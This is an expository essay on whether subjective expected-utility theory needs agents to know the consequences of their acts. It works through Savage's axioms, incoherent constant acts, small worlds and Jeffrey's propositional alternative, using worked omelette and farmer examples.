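# Can Rational Choice Be Defined Without Assuming That the Agent Knows the Consequences of Its Choices?

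## The question and the ideas it uses

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their acts will lead to. The orthodox view among the economists, statisticians and philosophers who work on it is subjective expected-utility theory, which says that a choice is rational when it is best according to the agent's own probabilities and values. The agent doesn't need to know what will happen, only to have opinions about how likely the possibilities are. To have those opinions, it must already have a list of possibilities, and usually also some idea of which acts lead to which of them. How much of this must the agent know before the definition means anything? And can a choice still be rational when the agent is mistaken about where its acts lead?

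### An omelette and a formula

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first edition 1954) explained the basic ideas with the example of a cook making breakfast. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten and must be used now or wasted. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it first, or throw it away without breaking it.

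| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (7) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

The rows are acts, the things the agent can choose. The columns are states, ways the world might be that the choice does not affect. For example, the egg is good or rotten before anyone touches it. Each cell holds a consequence, which is what results from an act in a state. For Savage, a consequence could be "anything that may happen to the person". The whole grid, called the table of consequences, is a function that assigns exactly one consequence to each pair of an act and a state. Savage identified an act with its row, so two acts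 with the same consequences in every state would be one act.

Savage's own table has no numbers in it. Those in brackets are the utilities of one imaginary cook. A utility is a measure of how good the agent finds a consequence, and this cook would pay one point to avoid washing a saucer, one point to avoid wasting a good egg, and a great deal to avoid going without breakfast. A probability, here, is a measure of the agent's confidence that a state is the actual one. It runs from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of its consequence in each state by the probability of that state, and add up the products:

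EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) × u(c(a, s))

In this formula, a is an act, s is a state, c(a, s) is the consequence of the act in that state, and p and u are the agent's probabilities and utilities. In Thoma's *Decision Theory*, the corresponding rule is to prefer acts with higher expected utility and to choose one with the highest.

Let p be the cook's probability that the sixth egg is good. The bowl scores 10p, since a bad egg there scores zero. The saucer scores 9p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 2p, and throwing the egg away scores 7p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − p. So a cook with p below one third should throw the egg away. The saucer is best when p is between one third and 0.875, and the bowl is best when p is above 0.875.

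If p = 0.9, the bowl scores 9, the saucer 8.8 and the bin 7.1, so the cook breaks the egg into the bowl. If the egg turns out to be rotten, all six eggs are lost, but the choice was still rational by the definition, because the formula doesn't depend on the egg's actual condition. A second cook with the same opinions who threw the egg away would have had a decent breakfast but chosen irrationally. Neither cook has to do any arithmetic. Thoma distinguishes using the theory as a method for deciding from using it as a standard for judging decisions, and someone who decides by habit or rule of thumb can meet the standard without using the method.

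### What the agent has to know

Daniel Bernoulli proposed weighting utilities by probabilities in 1738, but the modern form of the theory developed over about thirty years, starting in the 1920s. Zappia (2026), in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*, describes how the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way in 1926 to measure an agent's probabilities and utilities together, and how economists then neglected his essay for over twenty years. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who did not mention Ramsey, gave expected utility a set of axioms for gambles whose probabilities are given. Savage extended their result in 1954 to probabilities that are only the agent's own opinion, after which the theory seemed to cover every kind of uncertainty. A year later Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, complained that the rational agent of economic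 theory is assumed to know too much.

Simon pointed out in a paper that, under any of the usual rules of rational choice, an agent has to put a definite value, or at least a range of values, on every possible outcome, and so has to be able to say exactly what the outcomes are. These rules left no room for "unanticipated consequences". *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (McSweeney, 2010) traces the paper to a study Simon wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1953.

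The doubt was twenty years old by then. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a field study in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together and could not agree how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. According to his economics books, the managers should have compared what an extra dollar would bring on each side. They could not, because nobody had a measure of what either kind of spending produced, and their rough ideas of it were incompatible. One man thought of a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, the other as a place where children play with adult guidance. In terms of the omelette example, they had acts but no agreed table of consequences. Simon proposed that people in such a position search through their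 options until they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing.

Part of this complaint misses Savage. When Simon wrote that rationality is "bounded when it falls short of omniscience", he was describing a standard that the cook with p = 0.9 does not have to meet, since the cook has no idea whether the egg is rotten. Simon knew this perfectly well, and thought an agent with a full set of probabilities hardly less idealized than one with certainty. Who is right depends on what "knowing the consequences" covers, and it covers at least five things:

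1. Which outcomes are possible. The cook knows that breakfast can end in one of the six ways in the table.
2. Which state is actual. This would be knowing whether the egg is rotten.
3. What each act yields in each state. The cook knows that a rotten egg in the bowl ruins the omelette and that a rotten egg in a saucer does not.
4. How probable each outcome is given each act. For the bowl, at p = 0.9, the cook expects a six-egg omelette nine times in ten.
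5. How good each outcome would be. The cook knows how disagreeable it is to wash a saucer, or to have no breakfast.

The formula clearly works without knowledge of the actual state, because it uses probabilities instead. The other four are in question, for different reasons.

An outcome that the agent has never thought of has no cell in the table. If a cook has never heard of salmonella, food poisoning gets no weight in the sum, however bad it would be, whereas even a low probability would give it some weight.

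Ignorance of what an act yields in a given state looks easier to deal with. Savage considered a cook who is unsure whether one bad egg will spoil a six-egg omelette. He replaced the two original states, in which the egg is either good or bad, with four that also specify whether one bad egg would spoil the omelette. Ignorance of an act's consequences in a given state then becomes ignorance of the state, which the theory can handle. Savage thought it obvious that the same move works everywhere.

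An agent can calculate the probabilities of outcomes from the table and the probabilities of the states, but can also have them without a table. A cook may know that one in ten omelettes made this way goes wrong without having a theory of why. Von Neumann and Morgenstern likewise describe gambles as lists of prizes with a probability for each, and Thoma remarks that such a theory need not mention states at all. People also often learn how good an outcome is only when they get it. Simon counted certainty about one's present and future evaluations among the classical model's requirements.

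The usual textbook grades of ignorance are not much help here. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, lists four: certainty, when the agent knows the true state; risk, when it knows the probabilities of the states; uncertainty, when it can form a judgement about those probabilities; and ignorance, when it knows nothing about the states. All four are grades of knowledge about the states, which are the columns of the table. The consequences, in the cells, are taken as given. Bradley acknowledges that some problems fit no table, because the agent cannot identify its options, the factors that decide how they turn out, or the consequences. He treats the theory as conditional: *if* somebody can frame a problem as a table of states and consequences, the rational choice is the one with the highest expected utility. This is defensible, but it leaves the hard part, framing the problem, to whoever draws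 up the table.

The definition raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The formal question is which items on the list the agent needs, and in what form, for "the act with the highest expected utility" to refer to anything. The normative question is what standard a choice must meet to count as rational. Suppose the cook's probability of 0.9 is wishful thinking, the date on the box supports no more than 0.5, and the egg is in fact rotten. Then the bowl is best by the cook's belief, the saucer by the evidence (it scores 8, against 7.5 for the bin and 5 for the bowl), and the bin by the facts. The formula works in all three cases, but it does not determine which probabilities to put into it.

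Savage defined rational choice in terms of what the agent believes. He held that two reasonable people can have different degrees of confidence given the same evidence, and he asked each of them to be consistent. He compared his axioms to the laws of logic, which expose contradictions but don't show what is true, and said that their main use for him was "to police my own decisions for consistency". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats this as a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside which values are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. A critic can accept that the account is coherent and still think it too minimal to count as an account of rationality.

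### Where the numbers come from

Decision theorists usually derive probabilities and utilities like the cook's from the agent's preferences, using a representation theorem. According to such a theorem, preferences that obey certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. All the classic versions assume completeness and transitivity, and each adds further axioms of its own. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent. Transitivity means that an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.

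Utilities are the clearest example of how preferences can yield numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example with three holiday cities, but the same method works with omelettes. Suppose the cook can choose between a five-egg omelette for certain and a gamble that gives a six-egg omelette with chance x and no omelette otherwise. The cook takes the gamble when x is close to 1, takes the sure omelette when x is close to 0, and has no preference at some point in between. If that point is x = 0.8, the five-egg omelette has a utility of 8 on a scale where no omelette is 0 and a six-egg omelette is 10. The numbers at the ends of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so doubling all the utilities and adding fifty leaves every comparison between acts unchanged.

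Once an agent's utilities are known, its choices also reveal its probabilities. If a cook with the utilities in the table is indifferent between the bowl and the saucer, that cook's p must be 0.875, the only value at which 10p equals 7 + 2p. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes probabilities and derives utilities. Savage's theorem derives both from preferences among acts alone, but it needs strong axioms and imaginary acts that have the same consequence in every state.

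Decision theorists disagree about what such a proof shows. Thoma calls the two camps realist and constructivist. For a realist, probabilities are degrees of belief and utilities are strengths of desire, and these are real states of mind that an agent has whether or not its preferences are coherent. It therefore makes sense to advise an agent to maximize expected utility and to criticize it for failing to. For a constructivist, probabilities and utilities only summarize the agent's preferences. An agent that obeys the axioms already counts as maximizing expected utility, and one that breaks them has no expected utility to maximize, so the advice amounts to "have coherent preferences". Thoma puts Savage among the constructivists. Ramsey seems to have moved from the first view to the second. In his 1926 essay, he treated partial belief as something for psychologists to measure. Three years later,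 in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up that reading for one on which probability is a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. Zappia reports that Bertrand Russell took the note for a retraction and found it obscure.

How much an agent has to know depends on which reading we choose. On the realist reading, an agent who wants to use the formula must be able to find out by introspection how likely it thinks each state is and how much it wants each outcome. On the constructivist reading, it need not know either, since the probabilities and utilities are part of an observer's description of it. This weakens Simon's complaint but doesn't address the rest of the list. Savage's theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, but it defines an act by its consequence in each state, so it takes the possible outcomes and what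 each act yields in each state as given.

Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, asks whether people who choose under uncertainty face the states or create them, and whether an outside observer could ever see them. Anyone can crack an egg and look at it, but nobody can observe the columns of the table in the cook's head. If the table is part of how the agent pictures the world, it can misrepresent the world.

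### When the picture is false

An agent's model is its set of beliefs about how outcomes depend on its acts. The model is wrong if it gives false probabilities for the outcomes of some acts. Suppose three in ten eggs from the local shop are rotten, but the cook thinks it is one in ten. With the true figure, the saucer scores 8.4 and the bowl only 7, so a cook who keeps using the bowl loses an average of 1.4 points a morning. The loss may well be temporary. If the cook considers three in ten at all possible and keeps breaking eggs, evidence for that figure will accumulate and the cook will switch to the saucer.

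A misspecified model is a set of hypotheses that leaves out the true one, so no amount of data can lead the agent to it. Suppose a cook assumes that the share of rotten eggs is either one in twenty or one in ten, and thinks these equally likely. Thirty of the next hundred eggs are rotten. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, now makes one in ten about 24 million times as probable as one in twenty. Although the cook has learned from every egg, the cook is now almost certain of a false hypothesis and still uses the bowl.

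A model can be wrong without being misspecified, as with the cook who eventually reaches the right answer. A misspecified model can also be right, at least for a while. If the true share were 7.5 percent, the cook with two hypotheses would start with exactly the right probability for the next egg, because 7.5 is halfway between 5 and 10. With experience, the cook would then move towards one in ten and away from the truth.

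## What Savage's theory assumes about consequences

In Savage's theory, a cook can be mistaken about how many eggs are rotten but can't doubt what a rotten egg does to an omelette, because Savage defined an act as a function that assigns one consequence to each state of the world. Savage thought such doubt could be represented by adding states that differ in what a rotten egg does. This works up to a point, but the agent must then have preferences among a great many acts that nobody could perform.

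### States, consequences and acts

The theory starts from a set of states and a set of consequences. A state is "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and exactly one state is true. Savage calls any set of states an event. If each state describes which eggs in a dozen are rotten, "at least one egg is rotten" is the event containing every state except the one in which all twelve are good. An act, which was a row of the omelette table, is in general a function f that assigns a consequence f(s) to each state s. The agent also has a preference relation, which ranks the acts.

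Machina lists three conditions on states. The agent's choice must not affect which state is true, no two states can be true at once, and together they must cover everything that could happen. It is hard to be sure of covering everything. If the cook cracks the sixth egg into the bowl and it turns out to be hollow, there is neither a six-egg omelette nor a ruined one, so neither column of the table was true. Under the first condition, someone deciding whether to install a lightning rod can't use "the house burns down" as a state, because the rod changes the chance of it. Machina makes the fire part of the consequence and uses a big lightning strike, a small one and none at all as the states. The rod then makes a difference only if the strike is small.

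The preference relation has to cover every function from states to consequences, whether or not anyone could carry it out. The omelette table has two states and six consequences, so there are 6² = 36 functions, and the cook can perform three of them. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and no omelette if it is good.

### The axioms and the theorem

Savage puts seven conditions, P1 to P7, on these preferences. P1 requires them to be complete and transitive. P2 comes from what he called the sure-thing principle, which he introduced with the example of a businessman considering buying a property. The man believes that the next presidential election will affect the property's value. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win.

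This version of the principle mentions knowledge, which the theory hasn't defined, so Savage states P2 without it. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what those consequences are. Suppose two bets differ only in what they pay if it rains, and both pay $5 if it stays dry. Raising the $5 to $50 in both bets should not change which one the agent prefers. P2 is the main reason the value of an act can be a sum over states. What the agent gets in one state adds the same amount to the total whatever it would have got in the others.

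P3 is the assumption that if the agent prefers one consequence to another, it still does so given any event that it doesn't regard as virtually impossible. Savage states this in terms of constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Preferring a consequence x to a consequence y means preferring the constant act that always yields x to the one that always yields y.

P3 requires a person's ranking of consequences to be the same in every state. Savage considers an apparent counterexample, in which someone can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. This person prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that the picnic won't be near water. Savage replies that the consequences are experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning a bathing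 suit or a racket. He thought the ranking of these experiences would stay the same wherever the picnic was. P3 is therefore partly an instruction to describe consequences in enough detail that their order doesn't depend on the state.

The other axioms are more technical. P4 says that the size of the prize does not affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on. P5 says that the agent prefers some consequence to another. P6 says that whenever the agent prefers one act to another, it can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing either act's consequence in any one of them, to anything, would not change the preference. Savage defends P6 by arguing that if a coin is tossed often enough, any particular sequence of heads and tails is too improbable to change the preference. P6 can hold only if there are infinitely many states. P7 extends the theory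 to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

The theorem says that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is exactly one probability function p, and a utility function u that is unique apart from its zero point and unit, such that the agent prefers f to g exactly when f has the higher expected utility. For an act with finitely many possible consequences,

EU(f) = Σₓ p(f yields x) × u(x)

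where p(f yields x) is the probability of the set of states in which f has the consequence x. The sum runs over consequences because, with infinitely many states, each single state has probability zero.

Savage derives probabilities from bets. In his example, a person holding a brown egg and a white egg chooses one and wins a dollar if it proves to be good. If the person chooses the brown egg, he or she thinks it more probable that the brown egg is good. In the theory, such a bet is an act that yields a better consequence if an event occurs and a worse one otherwise. P4 ensures that the prize doesn't affect which event the person prefers to bet on, and P6 provides enough small events to turn these comparisons into numerical probabilities.

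### A farmer with two seeds

Savage's axioms don't refer to knowledge, but his definition of an act assumes some. The theory represents "break the egg into the bowl" only as a row of the table. An agent who doesn't know what the act would do in some state doesn't know which row it is, and so can't rank it. Savage's reply is to split the states until the agent is uncertain only about which state is true, as he does for the cook who wasn't sure whether one bad egg spoils an omelette.

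To see how far this goes, take a farmer who must sow a field with seed A or seed B. Each seed gives either a good harvest or a bad one. The obvious states are a wet summer and a dry summer, but the farmer has never grown B in a dry summer and can't fill in that cell. So "dry" becomes two states, one in which B would survive and one in which it would not. There may be similar doubts about A, about pests, and about the soil. If the farmer keeps splitting states to deal with them, all that matters about a state in the end is what each seed would yield in it. The farmer might as well define the states that way from the start:

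| Act | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sow seed A | Good harvest | Good harvest | Bad harvest | Bad harvest |
| Sow seed B | Good harvest | Bad harvest | Good harvest | Bad harvest |

This table is true by definition, and someone who knew nothing about farming could fill it in. Everything the farmer believes about seeds and weather now goes into the probabilities of the four states. Suppose these are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, from left to right. Then A has a 0.7 chance of a good harvest and B has a 0.5 chance. If a good harvest has a utility of 1 and a bad one 0, these chances are also the expected utilities, and the farmer should sow A.

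The same method works for any finite number of acts and outcomes. With m acts and n outcomes, each act can lead to any of the n outcomes, so there are nᵐ states. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, argues that any decision by one person under uncertainty can be put in this form. In the lightning rod example, two acts and two outcomes (the house burns or it doesn't) make four states. Three of them match Machina's big strike, small strike and no strike. In the fourth, the house burns only if it has a rod, perhaps because somebody installed the rod badly. Machina's table leaves out this state, but a homeowner using this method would have to decide whether to ignore it.

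For the omelette, three acts and six outcomes would make 216 states, but most of them are absurd, since breaking an egg into the bowl never leaves a saucer to wash. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, therefore allows each act only the outcomes it could have. He also merges the two outcomes of throwing the egg away, because a cook who never looks inside the egg can't tell them apart. That leaves 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states. In two of them, the egg would turn out the same, good or bad, whether the cook broke it into the bowl or the saucer. These are Savage's original two states. In the other two, the results would differ, as they might if the cook were bad at judging eggs. Karni leaves it to the cook to judge whether this can happen, whereas Savage rules it out.

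Nobody can ever fully observe any of these states. In Karni's example, a patient who has an operation at Johns Hopkins will never find out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. A farmer who sows A and gets a good harvest learns that the true state is one of the first two, but not which. The farmer can still choose between the seeds, because the choice depends only on each seed's chance of success, not on how the two seeds' outcomes are connected. If the four probabilities were 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 instead, A would still have a 0.7 chance of success and B a 0.5 chance.

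Outside observers have more reason to worry about which states an agent has in mind. Schipper shows this with the Ellsberg paradox, the best-known objection to P2. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Bet A pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, B if it is green, C if it is red or blue, and D if it is green or blue. Many people prefer A to B but D to C. The two choices differ only in what a blue ball pays, and within each choice it pays the same on both bets, so this pattern violates P2.

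But four bets with two possible payoffs make sixteen states, and the usual description includes only three of them. Schipper supposes that someone thinks of the urn as 30 balls of each colour plus one odd ball, on which A and D pay and B and C do not, perhaps because this person doesn't entirely trust the experimenter. The bets are then worth about $34, $33, $66 and $67, so someone who maximizes expected utility prefers A to B and D to C. This probably isn't why most people choose as they do, but an observer can't be certain that somebody has violated the axiom without knowing which states that person considered.

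### Acts that nobody could perform

The farmer's four states and two outcomes allow 2⁴ = 16 functions, and Savage's theory requires preferences among all of them. That makes 120 pairwise comparisons, of which the farmer faces one. Only four of the functions assign every state an outcome that at least one of the seeds would produce there. Two of these are the farmer's real options. The other two amount to sowing whichever seed would do better in each state and sowing whichever would do worse. They would make sense if somebody who knew the true state offered to choose the seed.

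Schipper calls the remaining twelve acts incoherent. They include the constant act "good harvest", which has to yield a good harvest even in the state where both seeds fail, and the constant act "bad harvest", which has to yield a bad one even where both succeed. With states of this kind, every constant act is incoherent, which is awkward because Savage uses constant acts to define what it means to prefer one consequence to another.

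His definition of probability has the same difficulty. To find out whether the farmer thinks it more probable that both seeds will fail than that only B will succeed, Savage compares two bets with a good harvest as the prize. One of them gives the farmer a good harvest if and only if neither seed would produce one.

If the farmer adds a third seed and a middling harvest, there are 3³ = 27 states and 3²⁷ functions, or about 7.6 trillion. About 191 million of these are coherent, roughly one in forty thousand. Twenty-seven states are still too few to satisfy P6, so the farmer would have to combine them with something like an endless series of coin tosses, which makes the number of functions infinite.

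Nobody expects a farmer to go through such a list, but its length is less of a problem than the acts on it. Savage's framework requires the agent to rank even acts it thinks are impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of controlling whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers consider such acts the main problem with Savage's result. Savage wrote to the game theorist Robert Aumann in 1971 that he was "prepared to live with them until something better comes along". In Schipper's view, nothing better had come along 45 years later.

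Schipper considers three ways to avoid this problem and finds none satisfactory. One is to keep only the states in which each outcome would result from some act. For the farmer, these are the two states in which exactly one seed succeeds. Every function on these states is then coherent, since "good harvest" just means sowing the right seed, but the theory excludes by assumption the possibility that both seeds fail.

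Another way is to keep all four states and drop the incoherent acts. Then nothing the farmer chooses can reveal how probable it is that both seeds will fail, because every act that is left has the same outcome in that state. This does no harm if the farmer maximizes expected utility:

EU(A) − EU(B) = [p(only A succeeds) − p(only B succeeds)] × [u(good) − u(bad)]

In Savage's theory, states in which the seeds do equally well don't affect the choice between them, but they can under rival theories. In one such theory, the agent considers several probability distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected value. Schipper gives an example with three states, in one of which both acts lose $36. If the agent takes that state into account, the lowest expected values are $24 for the first act and $20 for the second, so the agent chooses the first. If the agent leaves it out, they are $44 and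 $48, so the agent chooses the second.

The last way is to accept incoherent acts. People sign self-contradictory contracts and sometimes end up in court over what the contracts entitle them to. But Schipper sees no general way to design an experiment in which people choose between such acts.

Karni is more hopeful because he thinks some impossible acts are easy to imagine. A constant act that always saves a patient's life can stand for a treatment that doctors haven't invented yet. In the same way, the farmer can imagine a third seed that never fails. "Both fail" then means that both *existing* seeds fail, so a good harvest in that state is no longer a contradiction. If we also add a seed that never grows, both outcomes are available in every state, and all sixteen functions become coherent. This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence. The farmer still has to rank acts that involve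 a seed nobody can buy, but that isn't hard with only a good and a bad harvest to compare.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa objects that choices among merely conceivable acts can't be observed even in principle. Karni replies that real bets are enough to find the probabilities. In a race between two horses, the constant act "the first horse wins" would mean holding a race that the second horse could not win. Nobody can offer such a race, but a bookmaker can offer bets on the first horse, and the odds that people accept show how likely they think it is to win.

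This only partly helps the farmer. If the farmer sows A, a neighbour can settle a bet on A's harvest. But to settle a bet that both seeds will fail, somebody would have to sow the same field with A and with B in the same season. Karni has the same problem with mutually exclusive medical treatments, and falls back on Savage's suggestion of asking people what they *would* choose. That may be enough for someone who uses the axioms to check their own consistency, but it no longer derives beliefs from actual choices.

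### How many constant acts the theorem needs

Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that Savage's proof needs a constant act for every consequence, though he never listed this among his axioms. They object to requiring the agent to treat impossible fantasies as if they were real, but not to assuming that it is perfect at logic and arithmetic. Suppose a traveller chooses the plane over the train. "Arrived by plane at noon" is a consequence of that choice if the flight leaves as usual, but the constant-act assumption requires the traveller to evaluate it even in the state where the airline has cancelled the flight. The assumption also requires the cook to evaluate a good six-egg omelette made from five good eggs and a rotten one. The cook may be able to imagine this, but must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside possible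 breakfasts.

Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent is not indifferent between them. Suppose these are receiving $100 whatever happens and receiving nothing whatever happens, with utilities of 1 and 0. Bets between them determine the agent's probabilities, as in Savage's proof. We can then find the utility of a six-egg omelette from an act that yields the omelette if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten. If the egg has a 0.9 chance of being good, and the cook likes this act as much as a 0.36 chance of $100, the omelette has a utility of 0.36 ÷ 0.9 = 0.4. The cook never has to imagine the omelette in the state where the egg is rotten.

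The result covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences. Gaifman and Liu think this limit is acceptable because people choose among a finite number of options with a finite number of outcomes, which seems right for any decision that a person could write down. In an earlier paper, *Context-Dependent Utilities* (2015), they reject an easier solution, which is to replace every consequence with a sum of money. Savage's system was attractive because it could deal with consequences such as omelettes and swims without converting them into money.

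The farmer's two constant acts have to come from outside the table, because "good harvest" and "bad harvest" are the acts that cause the problem. Acts that pay fixed amounts of money will work if $100 is worth as much to the farmer after a bad harvest as after a good one. It may not be, in which case the farmer's utility for money is state-dependent and the bets no longer measure belief alone.

### Small worlds

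Taken literally, Savage's theory has the agent make a single decision in its whole life. If a bad egg ruins the omelette, the cook has to decide what to do next, so "break it into the bowl" is not a complete act. "Break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" would be better. To make the act complete, the agent would have to choose a plan covering every situation that could ever arise. Savage summed this up as "Look before you leap" and called it "utterly ridiculous" if carried to its logical extreme, since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. In practice, people apply the theory to problems cut down to a manageable size, which he called small worlds. He could not say how to choose one, and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

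Binmore (2017) complains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that modern followers of Savage treat his theory as the rational way to make any choice, although Savage meant it only for small worlds. The restriction also changes what counts as a consequence. Savage imagines a man called Jones who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. In a small world, having the convertible counts as a consequence. But it is an act with uncertain results in the larger world, because how much Jones will enjoy the car depends on whether he gets his holiday in the sun and whether anyone in his family falls ill. Savage doubted that people can ever come close to describing a true consequence, one whose value is completely settled.

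So the agent doesn't have to know the final consequences of its acts. It can stop at "has the convertible" or "good harvest" and use the average value of what may follow. Savage worked out when this is safe, and found a case in which it goes wrong without breaking any of the axioms. Take two small-world consequences, one better than the other. The probability that an observer would infer for an event E from the agent's choices is

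q(E) = p(E) × (average advantage of the better consequence if E is true) ÷ (its average advantage overall)

where p(E) is the agent's real probability. The two agree only if the average advantage is the same whether or not E is true.

Suppose the farmer thinks there is a one in four chance of a dry summer. In a dry summer the neighbours' crops fail and prices rise, so a good harvest is worth 3 units more than a bad one. In other summers it is worth 1 unit more. The average advantage is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, so q(dry) = 0.25 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.5. The farmer would be indifferent between a good harvest only in dry summers and a good harvest only in other summers. An observer would conclude that the farmer thinks the chance of a dry summer is one in two, which is twice what the farmer actually believes.

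The observer has inferred the wrong probabilities and utilities, but the farmer's choices are still right, because the inferred values rank the small-world acts in the same order as the real ones do. Savage called such a small world a pseudo-microcosm and thought it unlikely that anyone would be misled by one. In a lottery, for example, the numbers drawn don't affect how much anyone would enjoy the prize. But he admitted that he had no usable test for telling the safe cases from the others, and called this "ground for caution".

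### What "state" has to mean

If a state is an ordinary condition, such as a dry summer or a rotten egg, the theory makes the substantial assumption that the agent knows what each act leads to in each state. The farmer's table is wrong if it lists "good harvest" for seed A in a dry summer but A withers without rain. Better weather forecasts won't correct the error, because the formula takes the table as given.

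If a state is a list of what each act would yield, the table can't be false, so assuming that the agent knows the table adds nothing. The farmer's mistake about A is then to give too much probability to the states in which A succeeds, and a few bad harvests could correct it. The farmer still needs a full list of possible outcomes.

Whether the imaginary acts matter depends on where the probabilities come from. If the farmer simply has degrees of belief, as realists suppose, he can apply the formula to the two real seeds and ignore the other fourteen functions, so the assumption is harmless. For a constructivist, the probabilities only summarize the farmer's preferences, and those preferences must extend to harvests that no available seed could produce. Gaifman and Liu greatly reduce this demand but don't remove it, because the farmer must still rank bets on states that nobody will ever observe.

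A state could also be a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. It would include what each seed would yield, so the table would again be true by definition, but nobody could write down such a description. A small world is a usable substitute if the value of its consequences doesn't vary with its states. If it does vary, as with the price of grain, the farmer can still choose well, but other people can't infer the farmer's beliefs from those choices.

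To choose, the farmer used only the chance of a good harvest from A, the chance of one from B, and the value of each harvest. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory of rational choice that uses quantities like these instead of Savage's table.

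## Expected utility without a given table of consequences

When a farmer doesn't know how seed B does in a dry summer, Savage would split the dry summer into more specific states. Bradley calls the farmer's problem option uncertainty, and gives two reasons why splitting states doesn't always solve it. If some events are pure chance, even a complete description of the conditions may not determine whether the seed will grow. And even in a world without chance, the farmer may be unable to think of everything that makes a difference, let alone weigh it all up.

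The same farmer may still have a fair idea of how likely B is to do well. Several theories define expected utility in terms of such opinions, so nobody has to draw up a table of consequences first.

### Acts and outcomes as propositions

Richard Jeffrey set out the best known of these theories in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its representation theorem. Savage kept acts, states and consequences apart, but Jeffrey treated them all as propositions, which can be true or false. "The summer is dry", "the harvest is good" and "I sow seed A" are all propositions. The agent believes each to some degree and wants each to some degree. "I sow seed A" is an act only because the farmer can make it true at will.

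The value of an act A, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is

V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × V(A and S)

The sum runs over any list of propositions S of which exactly one must be true. P(S given A) is the probability of S assuming A is true, which equals P(A and S) divided by P(A).

Suppose that a good harvest is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and that the farmer thinks seed A has a 0.7 chance of a good harvest. Then V(A) = 0.7. The farmer could also take the weather into account. If the chance of a wet summer is 0.75, and A has a 0.8 chance of a good harvest in a wet summer and a 0.4 chance in a dry one, then V(A) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, which is again 0.7. The answer doesn't depend on how finely the farmer divides up the possibilities. The farmer also doesn't have to know what A yields in a dry summer, because the value of "A and dry", 0.4, is itself an average. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of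 Philosophy points out, the propositions in the sum need not be ultimate outcomes. Savage worried that it might not be safe to treat "has the convertible" as a consequence when so much depends on what happens afterwards. Jeffrey treats it as another proposition whose value is an average over the ways it could be true.

Jeffrey's formula also allows acts to change the probabilities. Machina's homeowner could not use "the house burns down" as a state, because a lightning rod makes a fire less likely. Suppose the house is worth 100, the rod costs 1, and the chance of a fire is 3 percent without a rod and 1 percent with one. Then going without a rod scores 97 and buying one scores 99 − 1 = 98. Someone who gave fire the same probability with or without a rod would never buy one, since going without is better by 1 whether or not the house burns down.

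This also matters for Savage's axioms, because the sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the agent's acts don't affect the probabilities of the states. The axioms are supposed to help us find out what the agent believes, but we can't apply them until we know which states the agent thinks are independent of its acts. Bradley concludes that Savage has to assume what he hopes to deduce, and finds it remarkable that most of the literature ignores this problem.

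### Preferences among things that could happen

In Jeffrey's theory, the agent has preferences among all the propositions it thinks possible. With two seeds and two kinds of harvest, there are four basic possibilities: a good or bad harvest from A, and a good or bad harvest from B. The farmer can join these with "or" to form fifteen propositions, each of which could be true. In Savage's framework, twelve of the sixteen functions were incoherent, including the constant act "good harvest". In Jeffrey's, "the harvest is good" is a proposition meaning that there is a good harvest from A or a good harvest from B.

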